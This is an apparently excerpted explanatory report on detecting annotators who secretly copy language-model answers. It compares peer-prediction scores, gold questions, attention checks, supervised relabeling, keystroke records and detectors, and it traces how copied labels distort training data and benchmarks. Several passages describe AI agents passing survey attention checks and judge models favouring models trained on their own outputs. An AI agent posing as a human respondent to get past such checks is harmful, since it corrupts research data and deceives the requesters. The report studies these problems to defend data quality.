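The simpler score can't distinguish the honest rater from the coin tosser, and it ranks the rater who always contradicts the model above both. The conditioned score gives zero to all three raters other than the honest one, because within each group their labels are unrelated to the colleague's. The simpler score's weakness fits the test results, where it did poorly when few cheaters used a language model and most answered carelessly in other ways. When the copiers used GPT-3.5 on toxic comments, its average AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

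### When the requester doesn't know which model to sample

If the requester queries a different model from the one the raters copied, most of the copied agreement can remain. Suppose two raters copy everything from one model, the requester samples another, and the two models give the same answer on 85% of items, as in the earlier example based on Hossain and colleagues' results. The two copiers would have an I of 0.51, nearly three times the 0.1875 for two honest raters.

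Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling every model the raters might use, calculating a separate score for each rater with each model, and keeping the lowest. Honest raters should score reasonably well whichever model the requester accounts for, while copiers should score badly on the one they used. In a test where each copier chose one of two models at random and the requester sampled both, this version performed more consistently than the alternatives. No copier in the test used a model that the requester hadn't sampled.

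Each additional model also makes it more likely that an honest rater will get a low score by chance, so the requester would need to adjust the cutoff. The list of models may still be incomplete, since raters can use different versions of a product or write prompts that change its answers.

The team considers copying less worrying when every copier uses a different model, because the copiers' answers should then differ enough for older methods such as Dawid–Skene to identify them as outliers. This was reasonable for the models they tested, but newer models make many of the same mistakes as one another. Two raters who copied different models whose answers match 85% of the time would agree far more often than two honest raters in the worked example, so Dawid–Skene might well rate the copiers as more accurate.

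### Raters who use the model selectively

The proof for simple copying doesn't cover raters who combine their own judgment with the model's on the same item. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which raters who answer "no" only if both they and the model would say "no" score higher than honest raters. In one version, I is 0.56 for two honest raters and 0.64 for two who blend their answers. The researchers consider such schemes impractical because the rater has to do the work before mixing in the model's answer.

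But raters have easier ways to use a model selectively. Suppose two raters copy the model on the same half of the items, such as the longest ones, and judge the rest themselves. Among the items the model labels "yes", both raters always say "yes" to the long ones and sometimes say "no" to the short ones. Their labels therefore vary together with length, and I rises to 0.234, compared with 0.1875 for two honest raters. A rater would gain from copying this way once more than 40% of their colleagues did the same. The requester could sort the items by length as well as by the model's answer, but would first have to guess that length determined which items the raters copied.

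Other selective use of the model may improve the labels. Suppose a rater knows the answer to half the items and normally guesses on the rest, which makes them right 75% of the time. If they ask the model instead of guessing, their accuracy rises to 87.5%. Their conditioned score stays at 0.1875, provided that different raters are unsure about different items, because they kept all their own judgments and replaced only guesses, which were unrelated to other raters' answers. A low score is therefore better evidence that a rater adds little to the model than that they broke a rule against using one. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to separate harmful copying from productive assistance.

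Many raters also have to justify their choice in writing, and Zhang and colleagues sketch a version of the method for text. They tested it on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into a list of 19 numbers, each recording whether the review was positive or negative about a point such as novelty or clarity, or didn't mention it. The team then removed whatever each list shared with the list for a model-written review and measured how similar the remainders were. This separated real reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but the method's mathematical guarantees don't cover the text version, and the team sees plenty of room for improvement.

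### Honest raters who resemble the model

The calculation uses only the labels, so it can't show why a rater's answers resemble the model's. Someone who independently gives the same answer as the model on every item will score zero, just like a copier. If the requester removes everyone with a low score, they may remove sincere raters whose answers happen to be close to the model's, and people will then seem to differ from the model more than they do.

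A language model can resemble an ordinary member of a group of raters. He and colleagues replaced one human rater at a time with a model and checked how much Krippendorff's alpha changed, using a test in which a low p-value is evidence that any difference is negligible. The model was statistically indistinguishable from a person for film ratings (p = 0.004), but the test couldn't establish this for judgments about the truth of political statements (p = 0.155). A requester who looked only at alpha would probably not notice if one of the film raters had used the model for every rating.

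The conditioned method might still work on film ratings if people's ratings have something in common that the model's don't, which He and colleagues didn't measure. On matters of taste, though, people may have little in common. If honest raters in the worked example were right only 60% of the time, the value of I for two of them would be 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from a copier's zero without a very large number of items. A rater with an unusual but sincere perspective may also get a low score because few colleagues share it.

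### More accurate models

The models in these tests are now old, and better ones leave less for the method to detect. In the worked example, I for two honest raters is h²(1 − m²), where h and m are again the accuracy of the raters and the model on kappa's scale. When the model is right 75% of the time, I is 0.1875. When it is right 95% of the time, I falls to 0.0475, because the raters can show knowledge the model lacks only on the one item in twenty that it gets wrong. The requester would then need roughly 16 times as many items to separate honest raters from copiers equally well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models already agree with human coders about as closely as the coders agree with one another.

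No published study appears to have repeated the test with newer models or with raters known to have copied. Researchers have since used peer prediction for a different purpose. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a language model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that had been deliberately trained out of a model, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

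Their main proof shows that participants do best by reporting their own answers honestly instead of distorting them. It doesn't consider participants who discard their own answers and all report answers from the same outside source, so it doesn't protect against a shared model. In JABER, Yang and colleagues allow for a shared bias, but their method is for choosing what to do next about a single doubtful label and doesn't identify which raters copied.

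If models become much more accurate than people, the conditioned score could even be high for the wrong raters. Zhang and colleagues designed it for tasks where human judgment is the standard, and they warn that agreement among people that a superior model doesn't explain may no longer reflect the truth. In the earlier example, some raters preferred a polished but wrong answer about the year of a treaty. If the model regularly chose the plain, correct answer in such cases, those raters' shared taste for polish would earn them high scores, while a careful rater who checked the dates would seem to be copying the model.

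## Which checks that use other evidence still work?

Requesters can still detect copying, or correct the errors it causes, with evidence from outside the raters' labels. Answers the requesters already trust show whether labels are correct, and records of typing or pasting suggest where the labels came from. Supervised work shows how closely raters agree when they can't consult a model. These checks can't replace one another, because a copied label can be correct and a rater's own label can be wrong.

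### Gold questions and attention checks

Gold questions test accuracy, so a rater who copies an accurate model passes them easily. Suppose a requester asks ten gold questions and requires at least eight correct answers. A person who works alone and is right 75% of the time passes 53% of the time, while someone who copies a model that is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time. Adding questions makes the difference larger. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, the person working alone passes only 30% of the time and the copier almost always passes.

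A requester who wants only correct labels may be happy with this, but repeated testing would remove honest raters at a higher rate than copiers. If 80 honest raters and 20 copiers took three ten-question tests, and the requester dismissed everyone who failed any of the tests, about 12 honest raters and 19 copiers would remain.

The usual advice on choosing gold questions probably makes them even easier for copiers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that have clear answers and look like the ordinary items. For preference data, they pick the comparisons on which a reward model, an AI model trained to predict people's choices, is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the human choice on over 90% of the tenth of items where it was most confident. In their experiment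 with 90 raters on Prolific, performance on these questions predicted the quality of a rater's other work better than whether the rater obeyed an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The method may therefore identify careless raters well, but it selects questions that AI models tend to answer correctly.

Attention checks, which ask for something any attentive person can do, have the same weakness. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In the labeling task described in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two language models passed a check that only 24% of the online workers passed. Retraction Watch reported that when Prolific ran AI systems through its own survey, they outperformed people on nearly all measures of data quality.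 A requester who keeps only the raters with the best scores on such checks could end up favoring those who use a model.

However, people who use a model don't always use it for every question. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. Three commercial chatbots correctly answered the survey's comprehension question, but only 67% of suspected model users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think some people had a model write their longer answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. The comprehension question detected that carelessness, but it would have missed anyone who also copied a model's answer to it.

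Some newer checks use tasks that are difficult for AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 AI-agent runs. Passing such a check is good evidence that a person is present, but not that the person chose the labels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that warnings about AI in surveys confuse people who get help from a model with agents that complete surveys alone.

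### Gold questions that models get wrong

Gold questions can separate copiers from careful raters if the common language models get them wrong. Suppose a requester finds ten yes-or-no questions that a model reliably gets wrong, and passes anyone who gets at least five right. A rater who answers on their own and is right 75% of the time has a 98% chance of passing. That chance falls to 31% if the rater copies half of their answers from the model, and to zero if they copy all of them.

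Questions that a model gets wrong become harder to find as models improve. If a model is right on 95% of items, the requester needs trusted answers to about 200 items to find ten that it gets wrong. At 99%, they need about 1,000. Raters may also use different models, so the best questions are ones that several models miss. Kohli found such questions, but had 100 people's answers to check each one against.

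Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger problem here than with ordinary gold questions. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the key is wrong on 2% and the model, independently, on 5%. The model will disagree with the key on about 68 items, and it will be right on about 19 of them. If the requester uses all 68 as gold questions, more than a quarter will penalize raters for answering correctly. Someone therefore has to recheck the key's answer to each of these items before using it.

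Questions that defeat models may also be hard for honest raters. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 exam questions that all 60 models it tested got wrong. Most asked for the best or most appropriate option, and the study notes that this ambiguity can confuse people too. If honest raters were right only half the time on the ten questions in the example above, 38% of them would fail. A requester can reduce this risk by first trying the questions on people known to be working alone. When a question has many possible answers, the requester can also check whether a rater gave the same wrong answer as the model, which is more suspicious than any other mistake.

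The questions also stop working when models change. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. One question used a picture that resembles a well-known optical illusion but isn't one, because earlier models had tended to report an illusion anyway. The agents passed it in about 86% of runs. Two never failed, and the worst failed 43% of the time. Requesters who rely on such a question have to keep testing it against the models that raters are likely to use.

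### Labeling a sample again under supervision

A requester can draw a random sample of items and have people relabel them where they can't consult a model, such as in a supervised office. These raters should come from the same pool as the original raters, follow the same instructions and not see the earlier labels. Their labels may still be wrong, but they give a baseline for how people judge these items without a model.

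The requester can then compare agreement, the share of items given each label, and how often the labels match the model's answers. With raters and a model that are each right 75% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the results would look like this:

| | Supervised | Unsupervised, a quarter of answers copied | Unsupervised, half of answers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 65% | 72% |
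| Match between a rater and the model | 62.5% | 72% | 81% |

Supervision should normally raise agreement, if it has any effect, because raters have more reason to concentrate when they know they are being watched. Higher agreement without supervision is therefore a warning that something other than the task, which is the same in both settings, probably brought the raters' answers together. If the unsupervised labels are also closer to the model's, copying is a likely explanation. If they aren't, the raters may have discussed the items or used a different model. Lower agreement without supervision suggests carelessness, although a little copying from a weak model can also lower it.

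The share of each label can reveal copying when the model chooses labels at different rates than people do. Suppose supervised raters pick the longer of two chatbot answers 55% of the time and the model picks it 75% of the time. If unsupervised raters pick it 65% of the time, that is the rate we would expect if they copied half their answers from the model. This comparison would reveal nothing in the table's example, because people and the model both answer "yes" half the time.

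Matches with the model are much more informative than agreement when copying is limited. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the requester would need about this many items in each setting:

| Measure | A quarter copied | Half copied |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 6,600 | 390 |
| Match between one rater and the model | 390 | 90 |

These figures assume that the two samples are unrelated and that the requester queries the same model as the copiers. Comparing the same items in both settings could lower the figures. Even so, a requester who compared only agreement on a few hundred items could easily miss a project in which raters copied a quarter of their answers.

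Researchers have used the same reasoning to measure AI use in surveys. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* compared how often participants failed tests for AI agents in person and on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 2.4% in person and between 6% and 41% online, depending on the platform. Human mistakes could account for up to two-fifths of the failures on the platform with the 6% rate. Without the in-person group, a researcher might have attributed every failure to AI.

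Supervision can change more than access to a model. Before their main survey, Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students and randomly assigned some of them to use a language model. They didn't see behavior that was common online, such as browsing other websites during the survey. Supervised raters may also be nervous, or lack a dictionary or search engine that the rules allow, and either could lower their agreement. The requester should let supervised and unsupervised raters use the same permitted tools.

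The method is expensive per label, but the requester needs it only for a sample. It reveals copying across a project but doesn't identify individual copiers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that asking workers not to use models, or making models harder to use, reduced model use without ending it, so these cheaper measures can't replace the method. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms could offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, which would provide some supervision for people working at home.

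### Records of how raters worked

Records of typing, pasting and timing can help show whether a person produced an answer, but not whether it is correct. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using a model. In their basic survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They could not independently verify who had used a model, so these figures are estimates of suspicious behavior.

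Other records were less useful. People who often switched browser tabs were more likely to be suspected model users, and a rule based on tab switching classified 80% of participants correctly. But 77% of participants weren't suspects, so classifying everyone as a non-suspect would have been almost as accurate. Completion time isn't reliable evidence of copying either. Suspected users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. In the experiment by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, people who admitted using a model were faster than the others.

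The people a record flags may have given better answers than everyone else. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to flag about 9% of participants as probably having used AI or other outside help. These participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large puts the average flagged participant above about 93% of the others. Removing the flagged participants would leave a larger share of human answers but could make the data less accurate.

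Data from humans can also be poor. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the study behind Prolific's claim that AI agents are rare, covered 5,200 people recruited through ten platforms. Differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using a model for help.

Model use is harder to detect from records when raters give labels than when they write answers. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether people who appeared to use a model for written answers also used it for multiple-choice questions. Rilla and colleagues tested nine agents. Two could be detected from records of pasting in every run, and the other seven never could. No single check reliably detected all nine. Written answers distinguished the agents from people far better than timing and other behavior did, but a rating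 task may not include any writing.

Text detectors can't judge multiple-choice labels, but they can work well on long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labeled them as AI-written. Detectors have more trouble with short answers. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), a detector couldn't process 47 responses because of their length. In one comparison, it flagged ten answers that the researchers had judged legitimate, and rated nine of them as 100% AI-generated. The researchers could have been wrong about some of these answers, so the number of false accusations is unknown.

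Requesters often punish people on the basis of such signals. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who had collected written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed answers they believed a model had written, 39% had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers. Only nine researchers reported that workers had disclosed their use of AI. Contractors like those Cox interviewed could lose a job over a false accusation.

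Even a small error rate becomes serious when a requester tests the same people repeatedly. If an honest rater has a 2.4% chance of failing a test, as in the in-person study, and takes 20 independent tests, they have a 38% chance of failing at least one. It is fairer to look at other evidence after a failure and let the rater respond before they lose pay or work.

Closer monitoring would produce better evidence but intrude more on raters' privacy. A screen recording can capture private messages or medical information unrelated to the task. Xu and Malkin consider it a last resort and recommend telling participants about any monitoring. They told their own participants beforehand that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements, and paid everyone whether or not they were suspected of using a language model.

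### Comparing labels with an independent standard

Only a reference standard independent of the raters and the model can show whether the model made the labels more accurate, and the result can depend heavily on which standard the requester uses. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the X-rays once alone and once with an image classifier, 28 days apart. In the assisted session, students gave their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's, and could then change their answer.

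The team scored the answers against the labels in the public repository that the X-rays came from, and separately against the grades of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel graded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's answers or the students' answers. It placed 23 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased, and judged the other 27 healthy or diseased.

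| Standard | Images scored | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Radiologist panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The improvement was statistically significant against the repository labels (p = 0.002), but not against the panel in the main analysis (p = 0.178). The gain shrank mainly because the two analyses used different images, not because the panel had corrected mistakes in the repository labels. When the team used the repository labels for the same 27 images the panel had labeled, the gain was again small and not significant.

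Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images. Seeing the classifier's answers on these images led students to change 116 decisions to match the repository's labels and 26 to contradict them. The classifier was trained on the repository's labels for other X-rays, so students may have learned from it how the repository labels borderline cases rather than how to recognize disease. When Baltay and colleagues counted all the doubtful images as healthy, or all of them as diseased, the classifier made no significant difference.

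The classifier matched the repository's label on 61% of the images where the panel gave a different grade and on 82% of the others, so it didn't simply repeat the questionable labels. The panel isn't clearly more accurate than the repository. Before its members discussed the images, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 for healthy versus diseased. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, perhaps because they applied the scale differently.

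The classifier may still have helped a little. On the 27 settled images, seeing its answer led students to correct 61 wrong decisions and reverse 40 right ones, by the panel's standard, a significant difference (p = 0.046). With so few images, the main analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. Raw accuracy is also hard to interpret because 21 of the 27 images showed disease, so a student who always answered "diseased" would have been right 78% of the time.

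If the answer key for gold questions comes from the same source as a model's training data, raters who follow the model may score well by reproducing that source's conventions. Having a separate panel write the key avoids this, but the requester should report how well the panel members agreed before discussion and what happened to items they couldn't settle. Leaving those items out can remove the cases where a model has the most influence, and forcing them into one category makes the result depend on that choice.

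### What each check can and can't do

The table covers the checks discussed so far, including the score from Zhang and colleagues that compares raters' labels with a model's answers.

| Check | What it uses | Does copying fool it? | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, kappa and alpha | Raters' labels | Yes | Raters' errors are independent |
| Accepting unanimous labels | Raters' labels | Yes | Raters' errors are independent |
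| Dawid–Skene | Raters' labels and estimated accuracy | Yes, if enough raters copy | Errors are independent, or the few copiers use a weak model |
| Looking for dependence or shared mistakes | Patterns in raters' labels | Sometimes | The requester knows who worked alone or which answers are wrong |
| Ordinary peer prediction | Raters' labels | Yes, and it can pay copiers more | Very few raters copy |
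| Repeated items | A rater's own earlier labels | Yes | Poor raters answer at random |
| More reviews | Approvals and rejections | Yes, if reviewers use the same model | Reviewers don't share a bias |
| Conditioned peer prediction (Zhang and colleagues) | Raters' labels and the model's answers | Less often | The requester samples the right model, most raters are honest, and they know things the model doesn't |
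| Ordinary gold questions | Trusted answers | Yes, as a test of independence | The requester needs only accurate labels |
| Attention checks | Simple tasks or instructions | Usually | The aim is to catch carelessness |
| Gold questions that models get wrong | Trusted answers and known model errors | Rarely, if raters use a model the requester tested | The key is right, people can answer, and current models still fail |
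| Supervised sample | Labels from people who can't consult a model | No, if supervision is effective | Both groups have similar raters and rules, and the sample is large enough |
| Work records | Typing, pasting, timing or screen recordings | Sometimes | The task includes writing, and other evidence supports any accusation |
| Text detectors | Written answers | Sometimes, and they can't assess clicks | The texts are long |
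| Independent reference standard | Separately produced expert labels | No, as a test of accuracy, but it doesn't detect copying | Experts can settle the items without relying on the same model |

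## When does it matter that the agreement comes from a model?

The model's role in the agreement matters least when the labels record facts and the model is more accurate than the raters' combined answer. It matters more when the labels should show what people think, or when a developer will use them to train or test a model. Even accurate copied answers can mislead a requester who doesn't know about the copying.

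### The case for not worrying

If a rater is right 75% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time, each copied answer is more likely to be correct than the rater's own. A requester who only wants to know which customer reviews mention a refund might be glad that the raters copied.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides recent evidence for this view. Its three researchers, all PhD students, took one yes-or-no labeling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes. They labeled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 language models labeled the same texts from the same instructions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was similar within the two groups of tasks:

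| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between people and models, leaving out the oldest model | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

The team also recruited 165 online workers, who each labeled 20 texts from one task. These workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. A worker who secretly copied a recent model's answers would therefore probably have come closer to a careful person's labels.

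The study compares labels with each other, not with known answers, so people and models may have made some of the same mistakes. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a label is better just because a person chose it.

### A better rater can make a worse group

Requesters usually combine several raters' answers, so a model improves the final labels only if it is more accurate than the raters' combined answer would be without it. Five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority on about 90% of items. If all five copy a model that is right 85% of the time, each rater's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the majority's accuracy falls from about 90% to 85%.

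Copying the model's answer on every item improves these labels only if the model is right more than about 90% of the time. The threshold is 84% for three raters, 93% for seven and 95% for nine.

Copying a few of the model's answers can make the majority more accurate, even when copying all of them would make it less accurate. If each of the five raters copies a fifth of their answers from the 85% model, and each chooses independently which items to copy, the majority's accuracy rises from 89.6% to 90.3%. The copied answers correct some of the raters' own mistakes, and the raters still outvote most of the model's mistakes. If they copy more than about a third of their answers, the majority is less accurate than it would be without the model.

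These thresholds are too high for most real groups, because people's errors are correlated too. If five people are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, their majority is right on 81% of items in one of the earlier examples and 86% in the other, depending on which errors they share. A model that is right 85% of the time could match or beat them. Braha and de Aguiar describe a 1992 result by Ladha that majority voting can still beat a single voter when votes are correlated, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows.

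Hiring more people doesn't remove the errors they share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters. If people are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of about 0.17, the formula gives a limit of about 89%. A model that is right 92% of the time would be more accurate than any such group.

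Separate human judgments do add something in practice. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 German TikTok items for hate speech without seeing the online workers' labels. The expert's kappa averaged 0.65 with individual workers and was 0.73 with the workers' majority. When the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96% of the time.

In a larger test, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a whole group of workers with a model. 415 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 3,177 segments of research abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The researchers collected 20 labels per segment with each of two interfaces and tried eight ways of combining them. The best combination was 81.5% accurate, while GPT-4 alone was 83.6% accurate. Since even 20 labels per segment didn't match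 the model, the workers may often have made the same mistakes. GPT-4 is now old, so a current model would probably outperform the workers by more.

### Using the model openly as one vote

If a requester can use the model openly, the choice isn't limited to people or the model. In the example with independent errors, adding the model's answer to the raters' own judgments works better than either alone:

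| How the requester gets each label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five raters copy every answer from the 85% model | 85% |
| Five raters each copy half their answers | 88% |
| Five raters work alone | 90% |
| Four raters work alone, and the model has the fifth vote | 92% |
| Five raters work alone, and the model decides 3–2 splits | 93% |

The last method uses the model where the raters are least certain and lets a clear human majority overrule it. Raters who secretly copy the model also add its answer, but they leave out their own judgments, which could have corrected it.

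He, Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit. When they added GPT-4's labels to those from the better of their two interfaces, two of the eight methods reached 87.5% and 87.0%, higher than either the workers or GPT-4 alone. The workers were better at recognizing findings, and GPT-4 at the other categories. The benefit depended on this difference, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the raters would add less.

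A requester can also give the model only the items it is likely to get right. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) had a model label half of one rater's items, chosen using the model's confidence. On one task, judging whether a summary matched a piece of code, this didn't significantly change agreement among the raters. Stable agreement doesn't prove that the labels stayed accurate, but the requester knew which labels came from the model and could check them.

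### When the labels record opinions

For factual labels, only accuracy matters, but many labels record how people react. Suppose 60% of women would find a comment toxic, and a requester wants to estimate that share. An estimate from five women answering separately would typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and one from a hundred women by about 5. If they all paste the comment into the same model and it answers "toxic", the estimate is 100%, which is off by 40 points whether there are five women or a hundred. The copied label could count as correct because "toxic" is the majority view, but the dataset no longer shows that two in five women disagree.

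Models can estimate such shares well when asked to. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of each target group had rated for themselves. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of each group would find a comment toxic. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

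They explain this result by dividing the average squared error of k combined estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Averaging more estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. People guessing what a group thinks share some errors, so averaging more of their guesses soon stops improving accuracy. A language model's estimates vary little from query to query, so a single estimate can be accurate if the model's bias is small, but repeating the query adds little.

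This advantage doesn't apply when raters copy secretly. Amin and colleagues asked the models for a percentage, while a rater who copies usually asks for one answer and submits it as a personal opinion. A requester who wants a model's estimate of the group can ask the model directly and compare the estimate with real opinions.

The models also did worse on more specific groups and generally on smaller ones. People were significantly better than most of the models at estimating how nonbinary people's reactions to a comment differed from men's. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the affected people to take part, even if their views can be predicted accurately. If a platform asks nonbinary users about its rules and they submit a model's answers, the platform hasn't consulted them.

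Contested categories raise a similar problem even when raters aren't asked for their opinions. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that majority votes of models matched human majorities well for clearly defined types of harmful election posts, but less well for satire. Two careful people may disagree about whether a post is satire because the post or the definition allows both readings.

Comparing several models can help a requester find these cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided the three people. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models' disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, was 0.25 for those texts and 0.075 for texts where the people were unanimous. If raters all copied one model, they would agree on the divided texts too, and the requester would lose this warning.

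The study proposes reporting a range when some labels are ambiguous. If 30 of 100 speeches clearly use moral language, 50 clearly don't and 20 could go either way, the share that use it is between 30% and 50%. Raters who copy their labels from the same model might instead agree on every speech and report exactly 42%.

### When the labels train a model

Developers already use language models openly to compare other models, score answers during training and filter data, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. Secret copying can bring a model into the same processes when the developer believes that people are making the choices. With preference data, a model's habits can then pass into a new chatbot:

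1. Raters compare pairs of answers and copy some of their choices from a model.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
3. The developer trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. Raters who use the same model compare the new chatbot with the old one, and their choices seem to confirm that it has improved.

In an earlier example, copying half their choices from a language model made raters pick the longer of two answers 65% of the time instead of 55%. With such raters, a new chatbot whose answers were longer but no better would win 65% of comparisons. The raters would also agree with each other more often, so the developer would have two misleading signs of progress.

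Training can also strengthen such a habit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in reward models to patterns in their training data and concluded that standard training can magnify small patterns. If raters choose long answers only slightly more often than short ones, that may be enough to make a chatbot consistently wordy.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a related case, in which large models judge smaller models trained on their answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the smaller ones. In four of six comparisons between pairs of judges, the judges gave the smaller models trained on their own answers win rates 16% to 28% above the average from both judges. The other two comparisons, both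 between GPT-4o and Llama, showed almost no difference.

The smaller models had learned from written answers, not from copied preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of secret copying. But it shows that a model can give inflated scores to another model that learned from it. The grading is most circular when a contractor asks ChatGPT to choose between two ChatGPT responses, because the model then helps grade itself.

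Copying might still produce a better chatbot if the model is much better at judging answers than the raters are. The developer could get the same benefit by using the model openly, and could then keep a separate group of people to test the result.

### When the labels test a model

In a benchmark, the labels are the answer key. If raters copied the key from a model, a tested model scores well by matching that model, including its mistakes. Take a set of yes-or-no questions whose copied key is right 85% of the time:

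| True accuracy of the tested model | Score if its errors are unrelated to the key's | Score if it is right wherever the key is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% |

When the errors are unrelated, the scores are too low but still rank the models correctly. When the better models have only corrected some of the key's mistakes, the ranking reverses, because each correction counts as a new error. The copied model would score 100%, above all three.

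Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this reversal always occurs under the assumptions in the last column. They also ranked ten leading models on a large multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Those answers were 79% accurate, but the ranking was badly out of order. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that newer models share many errors, so we can't assume the milder case in the middle column applies.

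High agreement with the correct scores doesn't rule out the problem. Dorner and colleagues show that if a model's copied and correct scores match on 90% of items, its overall score can still be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. In the worst case, the scores would reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so ranking them reliably would then require agreement above 99%.

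*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes a similar argument about search engines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Soboroff works, organizes tests with an answer key made by people who judge whether documents answer a search request. No search engine can score higher than the key, so if a model writes the key, no engine can score higher than the model. An engine that is better than the model loses points for finding useful documents that the model missed.

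Soboroff acknowledges that human answer keys set a ceiling too, and that a model can write a useful key if it has information the tested systems lack, such as earlier human judgments on the same topics. But a person is less likely to make the same mistakes as the tested model. When a system and its key come from the same model, the score can be too high. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a search system that scored consistently higher on judgments from the model it was built with than on human judgments. GPT-4's score also rose in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where its own suggestions had influenced the key.

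### Why secrecy matters even when the model is good

A requester who knows that several votes came from one model can count them as one vote. In the earlier example with three copiers and two honest raters, this raised accuracy from 65% to 81%. The requester could also replace the copiers with people who work alone.

The requester also pays for human judgments without getting them. Ahmed and colleagues mention a study that paid programmers $60 an hour to rate code summaries and collected at least three ratings for each. They add that hundreds of queries to a model can cost less than an hour of one person's time. If the programmers had copied their ratings from a model, the researchers would have paid far more than the model's answers cost, and they would have had no independent opinions to compare those answers with.

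Many methods for correcting a model's errors depend on a small sample of human labels. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 comments as toxic. The requester pays people to label 500 of these comments. The model labeled 30% of the 500 as toxic too, but the people label only 24% as toxic. The requester can subtract the difference of six percentage points and estimate that 24% of all the comments are toxic. If the people copied every label from the model, there would be no difference to subtract, and the estimate would stay at 30%. If they copied half the labels, it would fall only to 27%.

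That small sample can be very useful when the people work alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that even 100 human labels protected researchers from reporting false effects better than sophisticated corrections to model labels. If the people copied a model's answers, this protection could be lost even though the sample's size and the researchers' description of it stayed the same.

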